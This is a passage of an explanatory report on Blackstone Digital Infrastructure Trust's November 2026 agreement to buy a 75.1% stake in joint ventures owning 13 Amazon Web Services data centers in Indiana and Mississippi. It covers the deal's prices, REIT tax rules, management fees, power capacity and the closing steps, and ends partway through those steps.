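# Blackstone's purchase of a 75% stake in 13 Amazon Web Services data centers (November 2026)

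## What was agreed in November 2026

In November 2026, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, a property company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (ticker BXDC), agreed to take a 75.1% stake in two joint ventures that will own 13 new Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power and storage, and data centers house the machines that provide them. Nine of the buildings are in northern Indiana and four are in Mississippi. Amazon keeps the other 24.9% of the ventures and will rent back every building, so AWS will be the only occupant. The deal values the whole portfolio at $5.0 billion.

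The buyer is Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, a separate company with its own shareholders, not Blackstone itself, the New York investment firm. A Blackstone affiliate, BX REIT Advisors L.L.C., runs the trust under its *Management Agreement* (2026). The trust's shares began trading on May 14, 2026. *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026), a notice from the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes the offering as the largest "blind pool" offering by a company of its type. In a blind pool, investors hand over their money before the company has chosen anything to buy. The Amazon portfolio is the trust's first purchase.

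The two sides signed the contract on Wednesday, November 11. The trust announced it the following Monday, November 16, in a press release and in Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Form 8-K* (2026), the report that a company with US-listed shares must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission soon after a major event. The signatories are four limited liability companies with names like Jade IN Member LLC, two belonging to the trust and two to Amazon's side. They called the contract a contribution agreement, because Amazon will put the buildings into the joint ventures and receive cash and a minority stake in return. The main terms in the filing are these:

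| Term | As agreed |
|---|---|
| Property | 13 new buildings on two campuses, with 647 megawatts of power for computing equipment |
| Trust's stake | 75.1%, with control |
| Amazon's stake | 24.9%, without control |
| Gross value | $5.0 billion for all the buildings |
| Initial capitalization rate | 7.0% |
| Initial leases | 12 years (weighted average), with Amazon renting everything |
| Date after which either side may withdraw | December 31, 2026, unless extended |

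Press accounts mostly round the stakes to 75% and 25%, which is harmless. They also tend to give the lease term as a flat 12 years, but the filing gives a weighted average, so a single lease could be somewhat shorter or longer. More importantly, *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (Rojas, 2026) names AWS as the guarantor of the rent, while the filing names Amazon.com, Inc., the parent of the whole group.

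### The vocabulary, with one invented building

Most of the terms in this deal are ordinary property jargon, and one made-up example is enough to explain them. Suppose a company called Nimbus has just finished a data center worth $100 million. Nimbus is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud computing at very large scale, like Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Nimbus has built a powered shell, which is a finished building with a power supply and not much inside. Nimbus will add cooling, electrical equipment and servers, and will own all of them no matter who owns the building. The same split applies to the AWS portfolio. *AWS продаст Blackstone два кампуса ЦОД и тут же арендует их* (ServerNews, 2026) notes that the deal covers buildings and infrastructure but not the equipment they house. A subheading in the Chinese report *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (金融界, 2026) translates roughly as "buying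 the shell, not the chips".

Now Nimbus does a sale-leaseback. It sells the building to an investor for $100 million and signs a lease on it in the same transaction. The servers stay where they are, and Nimbus pays the investor rent every year. For Nimbus, this resembles borrowing in some ways, because it gets money now and makes payments later. But unlike a borrower who pays off a loan, Nimbus does not get the building back by making the payments.

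The lease is triple-net, which means Nimbus pays the property tax, insurance and upkeep (the three "nets") in addition to rent of $7 million a year. If those bills come to $1.5 million, Nimbus spends $8.5 million a year on the building and the owner receives $7 million. Under the opposite kind of lease, the owner might charge $8.5 million in rent and pay the bills itself. Both parties would have the same amount at the end of the first year under either lease, but not if costs later changed. If the county raises the property tax by $500,000, the triple-net lease requires Nimbus rather than the owner to pay the increase.

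From the rent and the price comes the capitalization rate, the number property investors use to compare prices:

capitalization rate = first-year net operating income ÷ price

Net operating income is the rent minus the owner's costs of running the property, before loan interest and the manager's fees. With a triple-net lease, the owner has hardly any running costs, so net operating income is close to the rent. For the Nimbus building, the rate is $7 million ÷ $100 million, or 7%. If the investor had paid $140 million, the rate would have been 5%, so a lower rate means a higher price for the same rent. The rate differs from the investor's return because it leaves out the effect of borrowing, any later rent increases, and the building's value when Nimbus leaves.

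Last, suppose the investor is a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns property and largely avoids corporate income tax by paying out most of its taxable income to its shareholders. If the building leaves $4 million of taxable profit after interest and depreciation, an ordinary US company would owe 21% of that, or $840,000, in federal tax before its shareholders received anything. A REIT that distributes the full $4 million owes no federal income tax on it, and its shareholders are taxed instead. But because a REIT can keep little of its profit for the next purchase, it has to raise large sums from shareholders or lenders. The trust's management agreement states that the trust intends to qualify as a REIT under sections 856 to 860 of the US tax code.

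### Three different prices

The $5 billion in the November announcement is the value of the data centers, but it is often read as the price Blackstone is paying for its 75% stake. Rojas's article opens with AWS selling a majority stake "for roughly $5 billion". Dina (2026), in *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*, a report for The Next Web, uses the more careful "valued at about $5bn" in the text, but the page's search-engine summary says the trust is paying $5bn. The headline of The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) is imprecise but not wrong, since a "$5bn deal" can mean a deal for property worth $5 billion. The trust contributed to the confusion by advertising a "$5 billion acquisition" in its own press release.

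The Nimbus example can also show what the trust pays if Nimbus keeps part of the building and some of the money is borrowed. The $100 million building goes into a joint venture owned 75% by the REIT and 25% by Nimbus, and the venture borrows $50 million against it. That leaves $50 million of the building's value for the two owners to cover. The REIT puts in 75% of that, or $37.5 million, in cash. Nimbus puts in no cash but leaves $12.5 million of the building's value in the venture as its stake. The REIT now controls a $100 million building and has spent $37.5 million.

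The AWS deal has the same shape, so three sums are in circulation for it:

| What the sum measures | Invented building | AWS portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value of the whole property | $100 million | $5.0 billion |
| The majority owner's share of that value | $75 million | about $3.76 billion |
| Cash the majority owner puts in | $37.5 million | $1.9 billion |

In the Form 8-K, the $5.0 billion is the "aggregate gross value" of the two campuses, before subtracting debt or Amazon's share. *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of a second filing by the trust that day, also gives the value "at 100% share" and lists transaction costs as part of it. If the total includes those costs, the buildings alone must account for slightly less than $5.0 billion. The summary gives an average of $385 million per building, which is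 $5.0 billion divided by 13.

Misreading the $5.0 billion as the price of the 75.1% stake would also make the buildings look much more expensive than they are, because it would value the whole at about $6.7 billion. 金融界, which treated the $5 billion as a valuation of the assets, calculated that a 7% capitalization rate implies net operating income of about $350 million a year. At a valuation of $6.7 billion, the same income would imply a rate of about 5.3%. Anyone comparing this deal with other data center sales would then conclude that the trust had paid a third more for each dollar of rent than it agreed to.

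The middle figure appeared in Spain, where Economía Digital's *Blackstone compra el 75% de dos centros de datos de Amazon* (2026) gives a price of 3.2 billion in its headline, with no currency. The figure is apparently in euros, since three quarters of the $5.0 billion gross value is $3.75 billion, or €3.2 billion at about $1.17 to the euro. It is a fair measure of the trust's share of the property, but it overstates the price because the joint ventures will borrow about $2.5 billion in mortgages, half the gross value.

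Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust expects to contribute $1.9 billion in cash from the proceeds of its share offering. Subtracting the $2.5 billion of loans from the $5.0 billion value leaves $2.5 billion, of which 75.1% is $1.88 billion and 24.9% is $0.62 billion. These amounts match the trust's rounded figures of $1.9 billion for its own contribution and $0.6 billion for the interest Amazon retains. The newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) compared the headline value with the cash in *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* and noted that debt makes up half of that value.

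Which of the three sums to use depends on the question. The $350 million of income should be compared with the $5.0 billion, because both cover all 13 buildings before debt. Dividing it by the trust's $1.9 billion would give 18%, which overstates the trust's return because part of that income goes to Amazon as co-owner and part to the lenders as interest. The $1.9 billion is the amount of its shareholders' money the trust is committing.

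A gap between gross value and payment is normal in deals of this kind. In June 2026, funds managed by Blackstone agreed to sell a stake in three Northern Virginia data centers to Digital Realty, a large data center owner. The gross value was $7.8 billion. Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone to Sell Interest in Three Northern Virginia Data Centers* (2026) reports that Digital Realty was to pay $3.5 billion in cash and shares for a blended 64% interest. A 64% share of the gross value would have been about $5.0 billion.

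### Whether the deal has closed

As of December 6, 2026, there was no public report that the deal had closed. Dina reported that when the trust announced the deal, it was due to close in the fourth quarter, subject to conditions. On November 25, Rojas wrote that it was still expected to close before the end of the year.

The parties signed the agreement on November 11, committing them to complete the deal if certain conditions are met. The buildings, cash and leases will change hands together at the closing. The mortgages are also not yet in place, though lenders have committed to them in writing, subject to their own terms and conditions. The trust warned in its filing that the transactions might not go through on the planned terms, or at all, which is standard wording for a pending deal and not in itself a sign of trouble.

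Either side may terminate the contract if the deal has not closed by December 31, 2026, unless they have extended the date under the contract's terms. Missing the date does not by itself oblige either side to pay. A $150 million fee is due when one side terminates because the other failed to close when required, and the terminating side can claim nothing more. ServerNews conflated the two situations, reporting that if the contract was terminated at the deadline, the party not responsible would be entitled to the $150 million. Until the closing, Amazon owns the buildings and owes the joint ventures no rent.

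## The listed trust that is buying the stake

Blackstone created the trust, chooses its purchases and charges it a fee for doing so. When the trust signed its contract with Amazon, it had been public for six months and had never owned a building. It had about $2 billion in cash from investors who bought its shares in May 2026 without knowing what it would buy.

### Raising $2 billion

The new company filed confidentially for a share sale on December 16, 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust files* (2026). US rules let a company submit draft documents privately to the Securities and Exchange Commission before publishing them. The company filed publicly on April 10, 2026, when Blackstone (2026) announced a registration statement but no price or number of shares. The filing listed $100 million as the amount to raise, a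 figure companies often use as a placeholder. Three days later, CoStar News' *Blackstone launches data center REIT in bet on AI boom* (2026) put the reported goal at about $2 billion.

On May 13, Blackstone (2026) announced that the trust would sell 87.5 million shares at $20 each, for $1.75 billion. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, had 30 days to buy more at the same price. They used the whole option, buying another 13,119,900 shares (Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, 2026), which brought the total to 100.6 million shares and just over $2.0 billion. Even at $1.75 billion, the sale was the third-largest stock market debut by a REIT, by Simpson Thacher's count.

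Nicholson (2026), in *Blackstone Raises $1.75B in BXDC IPO*, reports that the banks took $0.90 per share on most of the shares, leaving the trust about $1.68 billion before other expenses. Adding the extra 13.1 million shares, at $19.10 each after the banks' cut, brings the total to roughly $1.93 billion. The trust has promised $1.9 billion of that to the Amazon joint ventures, so this purchase will use nearly all the money its shareholders put in.

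Most buyers in the offering also received bonus shares worth 1% of their purchase, which cut their effective price to $19.80. Blackstone or its affiliates paid for the bonus. (Nicholson describes it as one free share for every $100 invested, which can't be right, because $100 bought only five shares. It should be one for every 100 shares.) Blackstone ordered up to $200 million of stock at the full $20, with no bonus, and agreed not to sell for a time. The full order would be 10 million shares, about a tenth of the company.

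### What the trust could buy

Blackstone had yet to identify any purchases when the trust's shares began trading, as Bisnow's *Blackstone's Data Center REIT Hits Its $1.75B Initial Target In Debut* noted. Tony Marone, the trust's chief financial officer, told investors on an August call that it had raised the money first to get to market quickly and be the first listed REIT for finished, leased data centers (Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, 2026). The trust expected to invest the whole sum within six to twelve months, according to Quartr's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) Registration filing summary* (2026), and it signed with Amazon just before six months had passed.

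In place of a list of properties, investors had the purchase criteria in the prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to buyers. The trust called these its "clearly defined buy box". New Project Media's *Blackstone has USD 25bn of near-term opportunities in sights* sets out the main criteria, and the AWS portfolio meets most of them:

| | Prospectus criteria | AWS portfolio |
|---|---|---|
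| Buildings | New and already earning rent | New, with rent starting at the closing |
| Tenants | Investment-grade hyperscalers | Amazon |
| Location | Mainly top US markets | Northern Indiana and Mississippi |
| Power per building | About 20 to 100 megawatts | About 50 megawatts on average |
| Price of each property | $250 million to more than $1.5 billion | $385 million per building on average |
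| Average price per megawatt | $15 million | $7.7 million |
| Lease length | 10 to 20 years on average | 12 years on average |
| Yearly rent increase | 2% to 3% | 2.75% |
| Initial yield | 5.75% to 7% or higher | 7.0% |

Credit rating agencies consider investment-grade companies unlikely to default, and Amazon's AA rating from S&P is well above the minimum for that grade. The largest gap in the table is in the price per megawatt. This is probably partly because the AWS buildings are powered shells, so the trust is not paying for the cooling and electrical equipment that some other data centers include.

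The purchase's location is its biggest departure from what investors might have expected. Blackstone had reviewed about $25 billion of possible purchases in Northern Virginia, Ohio, Phoenix, Maryland and Austin, but the first purchase by Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust is in none of these places. The trust had said only that it would buy "primarily" in top markets, and the $25 billion indicated what might be for sale, so the purchase does not break a promise. The trust can also argue that northern Indiana belongs to a major market, as its November filing placed the Indiana campus in "the greater Chicago data center market". The trust named no such market for the four buildings in Mississippi, which are harder to fit into its strategy.

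In its preliminary prospectus, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (2026) also said that it might "selectively consider" data centers still in development, which would earn no rent until they were finished. By August the trust's chief executive, Nick Pell, was telling investors that the strategy had "no development risk". That is true of the Amazon purchase, but the prospectus also allows purchases that carry this risk.

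Investors had also been warned that the trust might depend on a few tenants. The Next Web's *Blackstone wants $1.75bn for the first AI-era data-centre REIT* (2026) argued in May that the trust would be exposed "by design" if Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta substantially changed its spending on AI. It also cited high US share prices and the shortage of electricity as reasons for caution. With the Amazon deal as its only purchase, the trust would get all its rent from one company. Later purchases could spread the risk, but the trust needs new money to make them.

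### Why the trust cannot save up for its next purchase

To keep its tax status, a REIT must distribute at least 90% of its taxable income each year, leaving aside capital gains. It pays the ordinary 21% corporate tax on whatever it keeps. A REIT with $100 million of taxable income could pay out $90 million, keep $10 million and owe $2.1 million in tax. A REIT also owes a 4% tax if it distributes less than roughly 85% of its ordinary income and 95% of its capital gains during the calendar year.

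The rule applies to taxable income, which is usually lower than the cash a property brings in. The main reason is depreciation, a yearly deduction for a building's wear and age that requires no cash payment that year. In the earlier example, the Nimbus building left its owner $4 million of taxable profit after interest and depreciation. If the depreciation was $2 million, the owner had $6 million in cash and had to distribute only $3.6 million. Saving the remaining $2.4 million each year, the owner would need about 40 years to buy another $100 million building.

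A REIT must also earn at least 75% of its gross income from real estate, mainly rent and mortgage interest. A company whose only income is interest on idle cash would normally fail this test, but the tax code exempts income from temporarily investing newly raised capital for one year after the company receives the money. For most of the trust's cash, that year ends in May 2027. The timetable in the prospectus falls within that period, as does the Amazon deal if it closes on schedule.

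### Two quarters of interest

The trust's only income so far has been interest. Its second-quarter results for 2026 cover only about six weeks after the share sale, during which it earned $9.3 million on its cash. It spent $0.8 million on fees for an unused $1 billion credit line and $1.4 million on administration, leaving net income of $7.1 million. The interest equals a little under 4% a year on the money raised.

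The trust reported net income of $0.14 a share for that quarter, but funds from operations of only $0.07. Funds from operations, the profit measure that REIT investors usually watch, adds depreciation back to net income, so it is normally the higher of the two. The trust had no buildings to depreciate, and the two figures differ because they use different share counts. For net income, accounting rules required the trust to average its share count over the full quarter, including the weeks before the sale, which gave 50 million. For funds from operations, it used 99 million, the average after the sale. The lower figure is closer to what a shareholder earned.

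Associated Press' *Blackstone Digital Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) lists funds from operations as $7.7 million, or 8 cents a share, but this is the trust's adjusted figure, which also leaves out some one-time costs of setting up the company.

The third quarter was the trust's first full one. Net income was $15.6 million, or $0.15 a share, and adjusted funds from operations were $0.17 a share, according to secwatch.observer. The trust published these results on November 16 along with the Amazon announcement. Set against roughly $1.93 billion of cash, the net income comes to about 3.2% a year, less than half the 7.0% capitalization rate on the AWS buildings. (The two rates are not quite comparable, since the capitalization rate leaves out the trust's own expenses.)

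The 90% payout rule also covers this income. Net income for the two quarters totaled $22.7 million. If taxable income was about the same, the rule would require about $20 million in dividends, or 20 cents a share, which is a 1% return over four and a half months for an investor who paid $20 a share. Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust prices $1.75 billion IPO* (2026) reported in May that the trust planned to pay dividends quarterly.

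### A share price below the cash

The shares rose at first. They ended their first day at about $19.81, judging by MarketBeat's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026), which lists them at $20.12 the next afternoon, up 31 cents. They closed at $22.02 on May 27, according to Stock Analysis' *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. (BXDC)* (2026). On October 2 they closed at $17.27, according to Equibles' *BXDC · Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. · Financials*.

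The trust's shares barely moved after the Amazon announcement. FXEmpire's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. (BXDC) Earnings* (2026) reports a 0.3% rise, from $16.69 before the news to $16.74 after it. Even that small rise may have had little to do with Amazon, since the trust's results came out the same morning and beat analysts' forecasts. The shares then fell, closing at $15.33 on November 27, 23% below the offering price.

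This is odd because the trust still consisted almost entirely of cash. The $1.93 billion it kept from the share sale is about $19.20 a share. At $15.33, the stock traded 20% below that. Shareholders cannot withdraw the cash, though. Investors who bought the stock in late November were buying a future share of the AWS buildings, under Blackstone's management, and apparently valued each dollar the trust held at less than a dollar.

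The announcement can't explain most of the discount, because the shares were already 13% below their cash value before it. The further fall might reflect second thoughts about the deal, or interest rates and the mood about data centers, but the price alone doesn't show which. Blackstone's fee may also contribute to the discount, and is easier to quantify.

### What Blackstone does and what it charges

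The trust is an externally managed REIT, which means it hires another company to run it. That company is BX REIT Advisors, a Blackstone affiliate that also runs Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT), a much broader property fund whose shares do not trade on an exchange. The manager finds buildings for the trust and looks after them once the trust owns them. An investment committee must approve the purchases. The preliminary prospectus lists the committee's 14 members, all executives of Blackstone or the trust, including Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, and its president, Jonathan Gray.

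For this the trust pays a base fee on its market capitalization, the total value of its shares. The rate is 1% a year on the first $25 billion, 0.9% on the next $25 billion, 0.8% on the next $25 billion and 0.7% on anything above $75 billion. At the closing price of November 27, the calculation for one year is:

100.65 million shares × $15.33 = $1.54 billion

$1.54 billion × 1% = $15.4 million

At the original price of $20, the fee would be $20.1 million. The trust's market capitalization would have to grow about sixteenfold before any part of the fee was charged at 0.9%, the first of the lower rates.

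The manager can also earn an incentive fee of 0.25% a year on the market capitalization, but only for quarters in which the shares trade above $20 and return at least 8% annualized, or about 2% for the quarter. From $15.33, the shares would have to rise by about 30% to reach $20. At $22 a share, the fee for a qualifying quarter would be about $1.4 million.

Blackstone waived both fees for the first six months after the offering, which closed on May 15, so the second- and third-quarter results include no management fee. The base fee for the third quarter would have been between $4 million and $5 million, more than a quarter of net income for the period. The waiver ended in mid-November, at almost the same time as the Amazon announcement. Until the deal closes, the trust owes about $1.3 million a month for management of assets that are still mostly cash.

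This brings back the discount on the shares. Suppose a pool of assets is worth *V*, and a manager will take 1% of its market price *P* every year forever. If investors discount those payments at 7% a year, the fees are worth 0.01*P* ÷ 0.07 today, and the price should settle where

*P* = *V* − 0.01*P* ÷ 0.07

which gives *P* = 0.875*V*, a discount of one eighth. The formula is crude. It treats the fee as pure loss, while a company with its own staff would have to pay them, and it gives Blackstone no credit for finding better deals than others could. An eighth is close to the 13% discount at which the shares stood before the announcement. That may well be a coincidence, but the fee is large enough to matter.

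### Where Blackstone and the shareholders could part ways

The mortgages on the AWS buildings will not in themselves increase the fee the trust pays its outside manager, and a falling share price reduces it. The fee therefore avoids the usual objection to outside managers, which is that they gain from size. A fee based on a company's assets rises with every purchase, good or bad, and the manager can raise it further by borrowing to buy more. Marone emphasized this difference on the August call, and also pointed out that Blackstone and its employees own 11% of the shares.

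But a company's market capitalization also rises when it sells new shares, even if each share is worth less afterwards. The payout rule stops the trust from saving much, so it will have to sell shares to keep growing. If it sold 50 million at $15.33, it would raise about $767 million, and the assets behind each share would fall from $19.20 to about $17.90 because the new shares would sell for less than the assets behind the existing ones. Blackstone and its employees own about 11 million shares, and the assets behind those shares would fall by about $14 million. The base fee would rise by $7.7 million a year, so the extra fees would exceed that loss within two years, although the manager would also have more buildings to look after. The 11% stake therefore discourages Blackstone from selling cheap shares only up to a point.

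The incentive fee has its own weakness, because the test covers only one quarter at a time. If the shares rose to $30, fell to $21 and then gained 2% in a quarter, the manager would qualify for the fee even though an investor who bought at $30 would still be down about 29%.

Shareholders in a REIT with an outside manager usually cannot dismiss the manager themselves. In most such REITs the independent directors hold that power, and dismissal without good cause often costs the company several years' fees. New Project Media reported this trust's fees in detail but did not report the terms for dismissing its manager.

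Blackstone also has to decide which of its funds gets which building. It advises seven public US companies and funds, and some of their executives hold more than one post. Katharine Keenan chairs the trust's board and is chief executive of BREIT, as Nicholson notes. According to officer biographies from Blackstone (2026), the trust's chief investment officer, Mike Forman, is a director of QTS, a data center developer that BREIT and other Blackstone funds bought in 2021. Greg Blank, who runs Blackstone's infrastructure fund BXINFRA, is also a QTS director and sits on the trust's investment committee.

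The purchase criteria reduce the overlap between these funds to some degree, because QTS builds data centers and the trust mostly wants finished ones. But that difference also makes QTS a natural seller to the trust, and in such a sale Blackstone would have an interest on both sides of the price negotiation. The Amazon purchase does not raise that problem, because Amazon is independent of Blackstone and negotiated for itself.

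## The thirteen buildings and their power

Nine of the buildings form a campus in Indiana and the other four form one in Mississippi, with a combined capacity of 647 megawatts. One megawatt equals the electricity demand of about 700 homes, according to CoStar News' *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom*, so at full load the computers would use about as much electricity as 450,000 homes. The trust did not split the total between the campuses in its filing. If all the buildings had the same capacity, Indiana would have about 450 megawatts and Mississippi about 200.

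The 647 megawatts is "information technology power capacity", the maximum power available to servers, storage and network equipment. It excludes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. If those added 15%, the two campuses would draw about 745 megawatts from the grid at full load. Actual consumption may be lower, depending on how much equipment Amazon installs and how heavily it uses that equipment.

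### Where the campuses are

The trust did not name the campuses in its announcement, as Dina noted, or any town in the main text of its filing. It was most specific about the Indiana location, which it called the fastest-growing part of the greater Chicago market, according to secwatch.observer.

The trust is buying finished buildings, so the deal does not include Amazon's $7 billion project in Wheatfield, in Jasper County, Indiana, which Rojas discusses alongside it. Amazon broke ground there on November 12, the day after the parties signed the contract. The county commissioners had approved the 304-acre project only in June, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Jasper County approves $7B Amazon Web Services data center project*.

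The most likely site of the nine-building campus is New Carlisle, a small town west of South Bend. Amazon announced an $11 billion campus there in 2024 and had several buildings running by the end of 2025, so nine could well be ready by now. This identification is an unconfirmed inference from place and timing, and the match is imperfect. Amazon planned about 30 buildings at New Carlisle, so the nine-building campus the trust describes would have to be part of a larger site. New Carlisle is also in the South Bend metropolitan area, so "greater Chicago" would be a loose description. Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Project Rainier, a very large cluster of its own AI chips used by the AI company Anthropic.

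The best guess for Mississippi is Madison County, just north of Jackson, where Amazon announced two campuses in January 2024. This guess is weaker than the one for the other state because the trust's description would fit either campus, and Amazon has since announced another Mississippi project near Vicksburg. Unless the sites are confirmed, the tax breaks and local disputes around Amazon's projects in the two states can't be reliably linked to these 13 buildings.

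### What the trust buys and what Amazon adds

The path of the electricity shows what a powered shell contains. High-voltage lines bring power to the campus, where a substation reduces the voltage. Cables carry it to each building, where transformers reduce the voltage again and switchgear (large banks of switches and circuit breakers) divides it among the halls. If the grid fails, batteries keep the supply steady for the minutes it takes to start backup generators. The power then reaches the racks that hold the servers. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which chillers or other cooling equipment must remove.

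The landlord of a powered shell typically provides the land, structure, roof and a power supply to the building. The tenant usually installs most of the rest, including switchgear, batteries, cooling equipment, racks and servers. In a turnkey data center, the landlord also installs the power and cooling systems, and the tenant brings little more than its computers.

The exact division between landlord and tenant differs from deal to deal. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* (2025), a law firm guide, recommends that the lease specify who installs and maintains special equipment such as chillers and generators. For the AWS buildings, the broad division is clear, but the trust's summary of the contract leaves out some items, such as the substations and backup generators. Either could be on Amazon's side.

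Amazon's equipment on the two campuses is probably worth far more than the buildings the trust will own. According to CoStar News, hyperscale tenants often invest two to three times a project's original cost. Based on the $5.0 billion gross value, that would mean $10 billion to $15 billion of equipment. But that ratio may apply to more complete buildings than powered shells. Using the $15 million per megawatt that the trust assumed in its prospectus, the same multiples give $19 billion to $29 billion for 647 megawatts.

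This also makes it hard to compare the deal with the sums Amazon announces for its construction projects. Rojas describes the sale as part of a $33 billion Amazon program in northern Indiana, without giving a source. The figure is probably the sum of three announcements: $11 billion for New Carlisle in 2024, $15 billion for further campuses in 2025 and $7 billion for Wheatfield. At the portfolio's average value per building, the nine Indiana shells are worth about $3.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the $33 billion. But announced totals usually include equipment, so the nine buildings could account for much more than a tenth of the planned capacity.

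Amazon may not own all the equipment in its data centers either. ServerNews reports that AWS had earlier decided to transfer about $8 billion of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to a company created for the purpose and rent them back. Nothing indicates that those chips are in the Indiana or Mississippi buildings, but Amazon could end up running a data center where one investor owns the building and another owns the processors.

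Once the deal closes, the trust will probably have little role in running the buildings day to day. In another guide with the same title, Morgan Lewis describes a type of lease that leaves nearly all maintenance and operation to the tenant, often because the tenant wants to keep the landlord out after the shell is complete. A cloud company has reason to want this because its customers' data is inside. The triple-net lease that Amazon will sign also suggests that Amazon will run the buildings itself.

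### Who pays for the electricity

Amazon will almost certainly pay for the electricity, as tenants of large data centers normally do. The trust's filing describes the leases only as triple-net, a term that covers property taxes, insurance and maintenance but not electricity. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site and not a strong source, lists "all utilities" among the tenant's costs under a hyperscaler's triple-net lease.

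The sums are large enough that a landlord would not want them. Suppose the computing equipment runs at 80% of capacity on average and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale:

647 megawatts × 80% × 8,760 hours = 4.5 million megawatt-hours a year

4.5 million megawatt-hours × $70 = about $317 million a year

That is nearly as much as the roughly $350 million the joint ventures should earn in the first year, and it excludes power for cooling. If the joint ventures had to pay the bill out of a fixed rent, each one-cent increase per kilowatt-hour would cost them about $45 million a year, or 13% of their net operating income.

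A data center needs a connection agreement, which entitles it to draw a set amount of power at a given site, and a supply contract, which sets the price of the electricity. The trust did not disclose in the filing's summary who will hold these contracts after the closing. Amazon developed the campuses, so it or one of its affiliates presumably signed the original agreements. Amazon also has good reason to keep them, because it will run the equipment. In Indiana and Mississippi, a large customer generally has to buy from the utility that serves the area. If the sites are New Carlisle and Madison County, those utilities are Indiana Michigan Power and Entergy Mississippi.

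Which company holds the power contracts makes little difference to the trust unless Amazon leaves. A new tenant would need the same power and might have to apply to the utility for it. For that reason, Global Data Center Hub argues that the buildings' value after the first 12 years depends on their power contracts.

### The price per megawatt

Investors often compare data centers by price per megawatt, because power limits how much computing a building can hold. For the AWS portfolio the sum is:

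$5.0 billion ÷ 647 megawatts = $7.7 million per megawatt

This is about half the $15 million per megawatt that the trust assumed in its prospectus. It is also far below the price in Digital Realty's purchase of three Northern Virginia buildings from Blackstone funds in June 2026, which was about $27 million per megawatt. That figure is based on a gross value of $7.8 billion and on Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Digital Realty, which puts the buildings at 96 megawatts each, or 288 in all.

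| | AWS portfolio | Trust's prospectus | Digital Realty purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt | $7.7 million | $15 million | $27.1 million |
| Yearly net operating income per megawatt | $0.54 million | $0.86 million to $1.05 million | at least $1.76 million |
| Location | Northern Indiana and Mississippi | Mainly top US markets | Manassas and Sterling, Virginia |
| Tenants | Amazon | Investment-grade hyperscalers | Three investment-grade hyperscalers |

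The income figures are the price per megawatt multiplied by the capitalization rate (or, for the prospectus, by the target yield). They show that the Virginia buildings cost more mainly because each megawatt there earns more than three times as much. Investors also accepted a slightly lower capitalization rate in Virginia, a little over 6.5% compared with 7.0%, but this explains little of the gap, because at 7.0% a megawatt earning $1.76 million would still be worth about $25 million.

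Equipment is probably a large part of the reason a megawatt in Virginia earns so much more. Digital Realty mostly rents out data centers with power and cooling systems already installed, and its tenants pay for those systems through their rent. Latham & Watkins do not specify how the three Virginia buildings are equipped, but the rent suggests that they have these systems installed. With powered shells, by contrast, the 647 megawatts is what the buildings can support once Amazon has installed equipment at its own expense. Dividing the price by that capacity therefore leaves out the cost of Amazon's equipment.

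Rents point to the same explanation. The AWS portfolio earns about $45 per kilowatt per month, the unit landlords usually quote, and the Virginia buildings earn about $147. Compute Law Blog gives a range of $100 to $150 for hyperscalers with triple-net leases. Although it describes the landlord as covering "only the shell", its range probably reflects mostly buildings with their power and cooling systems installed. Otherwise, Amazon would have negotiated less than half the going rent.

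A proper comparison would add the cost of the missing systems to the AWS price. Those systems would have to cost about $7.3 million per megawatt for the total to match the prospectus assumption, and $19.4 million per megawatt to match the Virginia price. The lower figure seems plausible for power and cooling, but $19.4 million seems too high unless it includes some of the servers, so the missing systems are unlikely to account for the whole difference from Virginia.

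Location probably explains much of the rest. Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, and fewer than 1% of its data centers were empty at the end of 2025, according to prospectus figures reported by New Project Media. The national rate was 1.3%, and US rents had more than doubled in four years. If a tenant leaves a building in Manassas, the landlord can expect other hyperscalers to want the space. An owner of four buildings in Mississippi has less reason to expect that, so a buyer should pay less for them.

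The Virginia buildings already had tenants when Digital Realty agreed to buy its stake, so the rents were fixed before the price was. In a sale-leaseback like Amazon's, the seller and the buyer negotiate both at once. If Amazon had offered to pay $420 million a year instead of $350 million, the same 7.0% capitalization rate would have valued the buildings at $6.0 billion, or $9.3 million per megawatt. Amazon would have received more cash at the closing and paid higher rent afterward. The $7.7 million per megawatt therefore partly reflects how much money Amazon wanted to raise.

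Pell listed the buildings' "basis", a property term for what the buyer pays, among their attractions. A low basis can protect an owner if the first tenant leaves, because the building can be profitable at a lower rent. Whether $7.7 million per megawatt is low depends on what it would cost to build similar shells, with similar power, in northern Indiana or Mississippi, rather than on the higher cost of turnkey buildings in Virginia. If a developer could build them for $6 million per megawatt, the trust would be overpaying, but if it would take $10 million, the trust would be getting a bargain.

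## How the buildings pass into the joint ventures

The contribution agreement will have nearly the same effect as a sale of three quarters of the property, except that Amazon will receive much more than three quarters of the property's value in cash.

### The closing, step by step

In outline, this is what should happen on the closing day:

1. Amazon Data Services, Inc., the Amazon subsidiary that will be the tenant, transfers the Indiana campus to one joint venture and the Mississippi campus to the other.
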